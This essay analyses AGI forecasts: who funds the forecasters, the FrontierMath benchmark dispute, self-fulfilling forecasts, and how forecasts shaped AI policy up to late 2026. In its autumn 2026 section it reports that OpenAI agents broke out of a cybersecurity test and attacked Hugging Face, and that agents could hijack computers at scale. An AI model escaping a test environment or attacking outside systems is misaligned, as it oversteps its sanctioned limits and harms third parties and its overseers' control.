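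In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but partly agrees with the skeptics. Patel thinks it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, and has argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. An automated researcher might solve that problem quickly, but this is a prediction about a discovery that has not yet been made.

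A pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute after the release of GPT-5 separated the two questions. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, defined as two years containing as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. On the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Seeing AI reach that capability would therefore resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration.

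It would not resolve their disagreement about what happens next. The experts' median estimates for each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were above 18%, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap stayed wide even when everyone assumed that progress had tripled in speed. The exact figures mean little with only 18 participants, but the pattern matches Tadepalli's point.

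Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models nearly caught up with Anthropic's in public tests during the fall of 2026, while its reported results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Tadepalli takes this as evidence against a runaway lead, since DeepMind should have fallen further behind if AI-assisted research gave the companies leading in it a decisive and growing advantage. The evidence is fairly weak, because Anthropic may have much stronger models that it has not released.

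Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long been skeptical of short timelines, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that both think even a 20% chance warrants serious planning. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

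## Who pays for forecasts, and whether forecasts change what happens

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the future but draw on many of the same measurements, most of which come from a handful of nonprofits. METR measures time horizons, Epoch AI tracks computing power and benchmark scores, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs the LEAP panel. The people who fund this work often have their own views about AI.

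### The funders

Much of the money for forecasts comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It began making grants for forecasting in 2015, and its staff make predictions about the grants they approve.

The Forecasting Research Institute received $10.08 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's February 2025 grant notice, *Forecasting Research Institute*. A second notice, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, records a further $1.07 million to create a panel of AI experts.

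Epoch AI depends even more on the same donor. Its *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96%. It also works for companies whose progress it measures, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for investors such as Bridgewater. It holds some semiconductor and AI stocks, so its savings grow when investors become more optimistic about AI. It takes no position on AI policy and looks for projects where it keeps full editorial control.

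METR has stricter rules. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it significant free access to their models. Its donors include several foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that also supported RAND's work on evaluating AI.

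The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from one major individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded largely by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In September 2025 the project reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that 86% of the fund's 2025 grants went to work on AI.

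RAND works mainly for governments, but it reports that donors support much of the research at its AI center, which published the review by Sarma and colleagues. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of tax filings, shows $39.3 million in grants to RAND in 2023 and 2024 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Not all of this was for AI, since a gift of $10.5 million in 2023 also supported a graduate school and a center for the study of China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*.

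The review has a more unusual connection to the AI companies, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it. Sarma and colleagues directed the drafting and checked and revised the text.

Some of these donors have also invested in AI companies. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first funding round and that Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had also invested. Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, supports both METR and Epoch AI. Investors have a reason to welcome forecasts that make AI companies look valuable. But the AI Futures Project wants governments to slow those companies down, and a donor who cared only about the value of their shares would be unlikely to fund it.

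The critics depend on foundations too. In June 2024 the AI Now Institute's donors included the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the Omidyar Network, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. AI Now says its donors generally do not tie their money to particular projects and have no influence over its findings. Microsoft Research and DeepMind once supported AI Now, but it now refuses money from companies whose products it studies.

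Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar also belong to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the coalition's 2026 awards. Together, they came to less than the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in a single grant that October. The two groups of funders overlap, since the Packard Foundation is a founding partner of Humanity AI and also one of METR's donors.

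### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write 300 advanced problems for FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks that forecasters use most. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models on them, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

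The public learned about this arrangement in stages. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, but its contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before revealing who had paid. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model in December. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but did not explain until January 2025 who owned the problems and who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement, although the contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

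When OpenAI announced o3, it said the model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath problems, while other models solved less than 2%. Epoch AI had not yet verified the figure. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the result came from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the one OpenAI released the following April. The released model solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the episode the "collapse" of the benchmark.

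None of this shows that OpenAI used the solutions to improve its scores. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on LessWrong, an Epoch AI employee said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A verbal agreement is weak protection, but a later result provides a partial test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports results on 48 of the hardest problems, 28 of which OpenAI could see. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 hidden problems (25%) and three of the 28 visible ones (11%). If OpenAI had trained on the visible problems, the model should have done better on those. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the result concerns a later model than o3.

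Errors in the problems may have distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The survey respondents who predicted the 2025 score almost exactly were therefore predicting the score on a test with many errors.

### Results, questions and people

Funders could influence the results of forecasts, but there is little sign of this among the nonprofits. Open Philanthropy has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival, yet it gave the organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a $75,000 prize for their report, in which superforecasters considered extinction from AI very unlikely. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of its progress, even though METR needs access to the company's models and data.

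Funders have much more influence over which questions researchers ask than over the answers. Open Philanthropy funded the expert panel to forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects, and classified the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI" instead of forecasting. OpenAI wanted difficult math problems, so Epoch AI produced hundreds of them. Even if the panel answers honestly and the benchmark scores are reported honestly, we may learn little from them about, say, how often police arrest the wrong person because of facial recognition.

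Funders also choose which forecasters to support. Suppose that, of ten equally careful forecasters, five expect AGI by 2030 and five expect it after 2050. A donor who worries about imminent AGI hires four from the first group and one from the second. Now 80% of the funded forecasts give early dates, though no forecaster has changed their mind or adjusted their answer to suit the donor.

Shared funding matters when someone treats agreement between forecasts as evidence. Sarma and colleagues place more confidence in the shift toward earlier dates because it appears across independent methods. But Cotra developed *Biological Anchors* for Open Philanthropy, which has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch AI and Metaculus. The methods do differ, and the AI researchers who answer large surveys are a much broader group than these forecasters. Still, Sarma and colleagues warn that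 forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

### How a promise attracts money

Forecasts can also attract money to the technology they describe. Harro van Lente studied this process in *Promising Technology* (1993) and surveyed research on it with Mads Borup and two others in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). Barkett summarizes the central idea as follows. Promising a technology brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

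Van Lente added that a promise can turn into a requirement. Engineers say a technology could reach some level of performance. Once funders and competitors accept this, the engineers have to reach it, and anyone who works on something else has to explain why. A company that has raised billions of dollars by promising AGI within five years can no longer treat the date as speculation, and its rivals have to decide whether they can safely ignore the promise.

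Moore's Law is the standard example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. The American semiconductor industry later used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so the companies that made chips, equipment and materials could all plan for the same date. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A company that fell behind the trend expected to lose customers to one that kept up.

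But the industry could not make chips improve at any rate it chose. In 1975 Moore lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. The forecast helped companies coordinate on a physically possible pace, but it did not cause that pace.

Promises can also attract money without producing the technology. Sarma and colleagues cite Cyc, a project from the AI boom of the 1980s to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules. It received roughly $500 million over a decade and did not lead to AGI. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, promises about broad technologies survive such disappointments better than promises about narrow ones, because promoters can find another use for the technology or rename it.

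### When a public forecast can be right

A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes how likely the predicted event is or when it happens. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The rumor was false when it began, but the people who spread it can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right. Merton also discussed the opposite case, in which a prediction leads people to prevent what it predicts.

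Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast of people's behavior can be right without relying on luck, even if people react to it. They were *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, which Herbert Simon published three years before his lecture on computer chess.

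Let *f* be the published forecast and *R(f)* what happens once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

R(f) = f

Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and each point above 50% in a published forecast adds 0.2 points of support. A forecast of 52% would lead to a result of 52.4%. A pollster who understood this bandwagon effect could instead forecast 52.5% and be right, because that forecast would lead to a result of 52.5%.

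Such a number always exists if the result changes smoothly with the forecast and has fixed limits. A candidate forecast to get 0% cannot do worse than that, and one forecast to get 100% cannot do better, so somewhere between the two the forecast and the result must be equal.

The proof does not show that anyone can find the right number, since the forecaster has to know how people will react. It also fails if their reaction changes abruptly at some forecast date. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2035, but governments will ban it until 2060 if the leading forecast is earlier than 2040. No published date would be correct, because any forecast before 2040 triggers the ban and delays AGI until 2060, while a forecast of 2040 or later triggers no ban and AGI arrives in 2035.

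### A worked example

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 if nobody forecast anything earlier. Each year by which a public forecast is earlier than 2045 changes the arrival date by *a* years, because of the money and people it attracts or frightens away:

arrival = 2045 − a × (2045 − f)

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 without the forecast, and each year that the forecast is earlier than 2045 brings AGI forward by *a* years. If *a* is 0.4, a forecast of 2030 brings AGI forward by six years, to 2039, so the forecast is still nine years too early.

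| Effect of each year (*a*) | AGI arrives after a forecast of 2030 | Error in the forecast | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 2045 | 15 years | Only 2045 |
| 0.4 years earlier | 2039 | 9 years | Only 2045 |
| One year earlier | 2030 | None | Every date |
| 0.4 years later (−0.4) | 2051 | 21 years | Only 2045 |

When *a* is 1, every forecast fulfills itself, so a perfect record is evidence of influence rather than insight. When *a* is 0.4, the record is still misleading. A little-known forecaster who had said 2045 would have been right about what would happen without the publicity, but would look six years too late.

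In the last row, the warning works. The forecast of 2030 is 21 years too early, and the warning caused six of those years of delay. A forecaster shouldn't be marked down for a delay their warning caused, but they need evidence that somebody slowed down because of it. Otherwise, any forecaster who missed a date could claim that their warning had worked.

In three of the rows, 2045 is the only forecast that comes true, because the example measures the effect from that date. Suppose instead that everyone expects AGI in 2060, that it would arrive in 2045 if they kept expecting that, and that a new forecast brings AGI forward by 0.4 years for each year it is earlier than 2060. If someone then published a forecast of 2045, AGI would arrive in 2039. The forecast that comes true is 2035, which is 25 years earlier than 2060 and so brings AGI forward by ten years. A forecaster who privately expected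 2045 would have to publish a date ten years earlier to be right.

Nobody has measured *a* for AGI. Metaculus's median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, while spending on AI rose enormously. But better AI models caused people both to forecast earlier dates and to invest more, so the two trends don't show how much the forecasts contributed to the spending. The effect is probably small when the forecast date is very near, because chip factories and power plants take years to build. For example, a forecast published in late 2026 can do little to bring AGI forward to 2027. Over a longer period the effect may be larger, and a decade of talk about AGI may have done a lot to produce today's AI companies.

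Even the direction of a forecast's effect can be hard to predict. The AI Futures Project openly wants its forecasts to change what happens. In an appeal to donors, it complains that many influential people barely pay attention to AGI, and reports on about 35 exercises in which players act out AGI's arrival (AI Futures Project, 2025). The project hopes that people who take AGI seriously will be more careful, but some may decide to build it first. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

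### Whether investment is evidence

Sarma and colleagues treat the spending of large technology companies as an implicit forecast. In 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure. People who will lose money if they are wrong have a reason to think carefully. But the companies that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims. If a company's forecast persuades investors to pay for data centers, that spending is not independent evidence for the forecast.

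They also point out that companies may invest because they fear falling behind, even if they doubt that AGI is near. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion for a chance at a business worth $2 trillion. The investment is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 5%, so investing shows only that the company thinks the chance is at least that high. The business might not require AGI, since software that helps programmers and office workers could be very profitable.

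Despite these objections, Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal. They say their ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is. The rating for consistency is reasonable, but the rating for independence is hard to reconcile with their own point about circularity.

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a different test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, an argument they first published in 2023. They looked at real, or inflation-adjusted, interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them very rich, because an extra dollar will mean little to them later, or if they expect AI to kill them before they can spend their savings. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return, so expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates.

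If investors saw a 50% chance that within ten years they would be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar was almost worthless to them, a safe bond that pays out in ten years would be worth about half as much to them. Its annual return would have to be about seven percentage points higher. Long-term real interest rates in 2023 were far too low for investors to have believed anything like this. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that market prices did not reflect a high probability of transformative AI in the next few decades.

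This test avoids much of the circularity because interest rates depend on savers and borrowers throughout the economy, and AI companies have limited influence over them. It is much less informative about moderate probabilities, since a 10% chance in the same calculation would raise the return by only about one percentage point, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down. Finally, market prices reflect only what investors believe. Superforecasters and AI experts underestimated subsequent AI progress, so investors in 2023 may have done so too.

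Share prices are even harder to interpret. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). METR published its assessment of Anthropic the same day, but Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

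An investor could have had all these worries and still expected AGI by 2030. Share prices depend on the profits shareholders expect, and competition or regulation could keep those profits low even if the technology improves very fast. The fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence that AGI is further away. But it could help delay AGI, because lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money for chips and data centers. Forecasts that depended on those chips then become less likely to come true.

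## How forecasts have been used in policy

Governments can do more than investors to change when AGI arrives, because they can fund it, restrict it or ban it. Some critics think forecasts of superintelligence already drive these decisions. One way to check is to ask whether a policy's official text relies on a forecast, whether officials had enough other reasons to adopt the policy, and what followed. The answers are only a rough guide, since officials may act on forecasts they would rather not cite. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress in 2024 that policy discussions often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy.

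### The rules of 2023 and 2024

O'Sullivan cites an American executive order, a British taskforce and the EU's AI Act as examples of governments turning their attention to hypothetical future systems. The official texts support only part of this reading.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gives no date for AGI and does not use the term. It required companies to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. The order cited the risk that such models could help amateurs design weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. National security would have been reason enough for much of this.

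The computing threshold did contain a forecast of a kind. No company was known to have trained a model that large, so officials were writing rules for the next generation on the assumption that more computing power would bring more dangerous abilities. The EU later chose a threshold of 10²⁵, ten times lower. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the computing power behind the largest models was growing four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes

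log 10 / log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years

A fixed threshold therefore soon covers models that nobody considers unusual.

The order required companies to report the results of their safety tests but did not say what results were acceptable. O'Sullivan is therefore wrong that it made companies demonstrate that their models stayed within specified safety limits, though he is right that the reporting requirements were its strongest demands on private companies. The order also had sections on discrimination, workers, consumers and privacy. These led the White House budget office to tell federal agencies in March 2024 to stop using AI that affected people's rights if it did not meet minimum standards by December. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) notes.

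Forecasts played a larger part in Britain. The government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Before the international summit at Bletchley Park that month, officials published scenarios for AI in 2030 and wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, raised the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence but told people not to lose sleep over it. The government also had other reasons to act. Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, and the success of ChatGPT was reason enough to hire people who understood the technology.

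The institute's founding plan included the effects of AI on society, so O'Sullivan's description of its mandate as centered on "extreme, hypothetical risks" is too narrow for the original institute. The description fits better after February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the government also gave it a new team to study crimes people already commit with AI, such as fraud and the production of child abuse images.

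The EU's AI Act is the weakest of O'Sullivan's examples. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. If a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The risks the act describes include models that copy themselves or escape human control, as well as discrimination and disinformation, and it gives no date for AGI.

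The EU AI Act's heaviest fines, up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, are for banned uses such as social scoring. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3%. This is hard to reconcile with O'Sullivan's conclusion that political energy "clusters around future, speculative systems", though he acknowledges that the act tries to regulate present harms. The timetable fits his conclusion better, since the duties for powerful models began to apply in August 2025, while the EU has postponed those for high-risk uses until at least December 2027.

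### A crash program or a ban

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it described as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI and data center companies would receive multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

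The recommendation included no date or probability, but a crash program makes sense only if the goal is fairly close. Rivalry with China would have been reason enough to spend more on AI and chips, but not to make AGI the target unless the commissioners also believed that someone could build it soon.

The Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race, but with a different goal. Its July 2025 plan, quoted in Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), described America as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan's 103 recommendations did not depend on any forecast of AGI, and most were actions that agencies could start immediately. In November 2025, Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission again invoked the Manhattan Project, this time for a program to use AI in scientific research.

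Fisher and Severini trace the link between predicting superhuman machines and racing to build them back to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author. In 1993 Vinge argued that such machines would give their owners so large an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that this belief creates pressure to compete. It can do so even if it is false, because each side only needs to fear that the other will succeed.

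People with the same expectation have used it to argue for stopping. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded that "we must take those warnings seriously" and made proposals for international governance.

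Of these cases, Guterres's response has the clearest link to a warning about future AI. But the statement he was answering gave no date or probability, so he was responding to the standing of the people who signed it. Fisher and Severini object that he presented experts as united, when many of them doubt that AGI will transform society at all.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. This one did mention timing, noting that leading companies aimed to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

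Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need approval to deploy such systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

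Of the two main measures, a pause on today's most advanced AI development depends more on forecasts than a ban on superintelligence does. A pause has major drawbacks immediately, so it is much easier to justify if the danger is near. A ban has very little downside if superintelligence is a century away, because nobody is about to build it.

The sponsors' definition blurs this distinction. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to AI that far exceeds the best people. Some people who welcomed GPT-6 Astra as AGI in September would presumably say it already qualifies. A court deciding whether to send someone to prison would then have to settle a question that AI researchers have not settled.

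### A reader of *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

The scenario reached one of the most powerful people in the country within weeks of its publication, which is rare for a forecast. Its influence on policy is much harder to show. Its authors want governments to slow AI down, and they wrote about a race with China partly to show how it could end in disaster. Vance cited the same race as a reason slowing down might be impossible, and two months later the administration published its plan to win the race.

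### Autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026 the administration had accepted a little oversight. A June executive order let the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026), but companies could decline to take part. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the tests to be mandatory, citing the speed of AI progress, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The article predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

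In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public alarm grew in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher, giving up his equity to leave. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

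Coxon's sacrifice makes it unlikely that he was trying to raise the value of Anthropic's shares. But his best evidence was about how companies behave under pressure. Working at Anthropic would have taught him a lot about that, and less about whether AI will destroy humanity.

A few days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He worried that in six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

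That forecast has a window, from March to September 2027, but no probability. It would also be difficult to score because Amodei wrote about what agents "could be capable of". If no such attack happens, people will disagree about whether one was possible.

His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
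- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The attack on Hugging Face would be a good reason for the first step even if AI never improved again. The case for the limits on pace depends much more on the forecast, because they are worthwhile only if AI would otherwise advance faster than the work on safety.

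Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra time would have been of little use. He now thinks that one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. By this argument, a slowdown can come too early as well as too late, so timing matters more than it does for people who want a permanent ban.

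Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want everyone to slow down. This is a good reason to let somebody else set the limits, though it would apply to any leading company that proposed them, even sincerely.

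On September 14, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House. There, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

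On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House announced "The Era of Super Intelligence" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Politico saw the order as an attempt to rebrand AI amid calls to rein it in, according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended in late November. In early December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump said the technology "might be too super" at times. He has asked Congress to put the new name into law. If Congress did, a bill to ban superintelligence would need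 a different term for what it bans, because "superintelligence" would also cover the chatbots on government websites.

Trump's AI policy varied during the fall. In early October he turned down cooperation with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House had just agreed to an incident hotline with China. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump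 warns against robust regulations* (2026).

None of these reported remarks contains a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Public alarm, the companies' own warnings and rivalry with China are enough to explain the remarks. So far, the remarks have led to a task force and a voluntary accord, but no binding limit on what companies may build.

### Anthropic's bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require evaluators to have a license and would override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the provision on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

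Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials would have to prove a forecast. Amodei had warned in September of a disaster that might become possible in six to 12 months. A judge could reasonably decide that a danger six months away, with no stated probability, was not imminent. The government would then have to wait for better evidence, which would leave it less time to act.

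At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a more demanding law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed some training.

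### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Between the leaked bill and the second essay, Anthropic applied a rule of its own that works very differently. Its safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has greatly accelerated. A 2025 version put this at a year in which the effective compute behind the most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the earlier growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was

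35 × 35 ≈ 1,200-fold growth in one year

which the company rounded to 1,000.

The rule applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. On November 10, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on its observations of current models. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that the company's progress had almost doubled in speed.

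Anthropic's rule can take effect because of a forecast alone. Most of the other rules in this section take effect only after something has happened, such as a company using a certain amount of computing power or a model showing a dangerous ability in a test.

Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare. Suppose better safeguards take nine months to build, and in November 2026 a company correctly expects to cross a dangerous threshold in August 2027. If it starts work immediately, the safeguards are ready in August. If it waits until it observes the acceleration, they are ready in May 2028, after nine months without them. If the forecast is wrong, the company has only built its safeguards too early.

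RAND advised basing security measures on abilities that AI has already demonstrated. This is sensible for a government restricting other people, who can fairly ask for evidence. A company restricting itself can act on less evidence. But the same company makes the forecast, holds most of the data behind it and decides whether it has crossed the threshold in its own policy. A more optimistic company with an identical policy could expect slower progress and carry on, and outsiders would find it hard to object without seeing its data.

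A company selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding a risk but seldom for disclosing too many, so Anthropic's lawyers may have preferred to declare the threshold met in a doubtful case. But investors could sue over a statement the company knew to be false, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic expects than an essay or interview would be.

### The same date with different remedies

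*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) says that a recent paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Officials could agree on that date and still draw quite different conclusions from it.

| How they see AI | What 2028 would mean to them | What they would do |
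|---|---|---|
| A race | China might get there first | Fund AI, speed up construction and avoid rules that slow companies down |
| A danger | Safeguards might not be ready | Ban or slow the most advanced AI, and test it before release |
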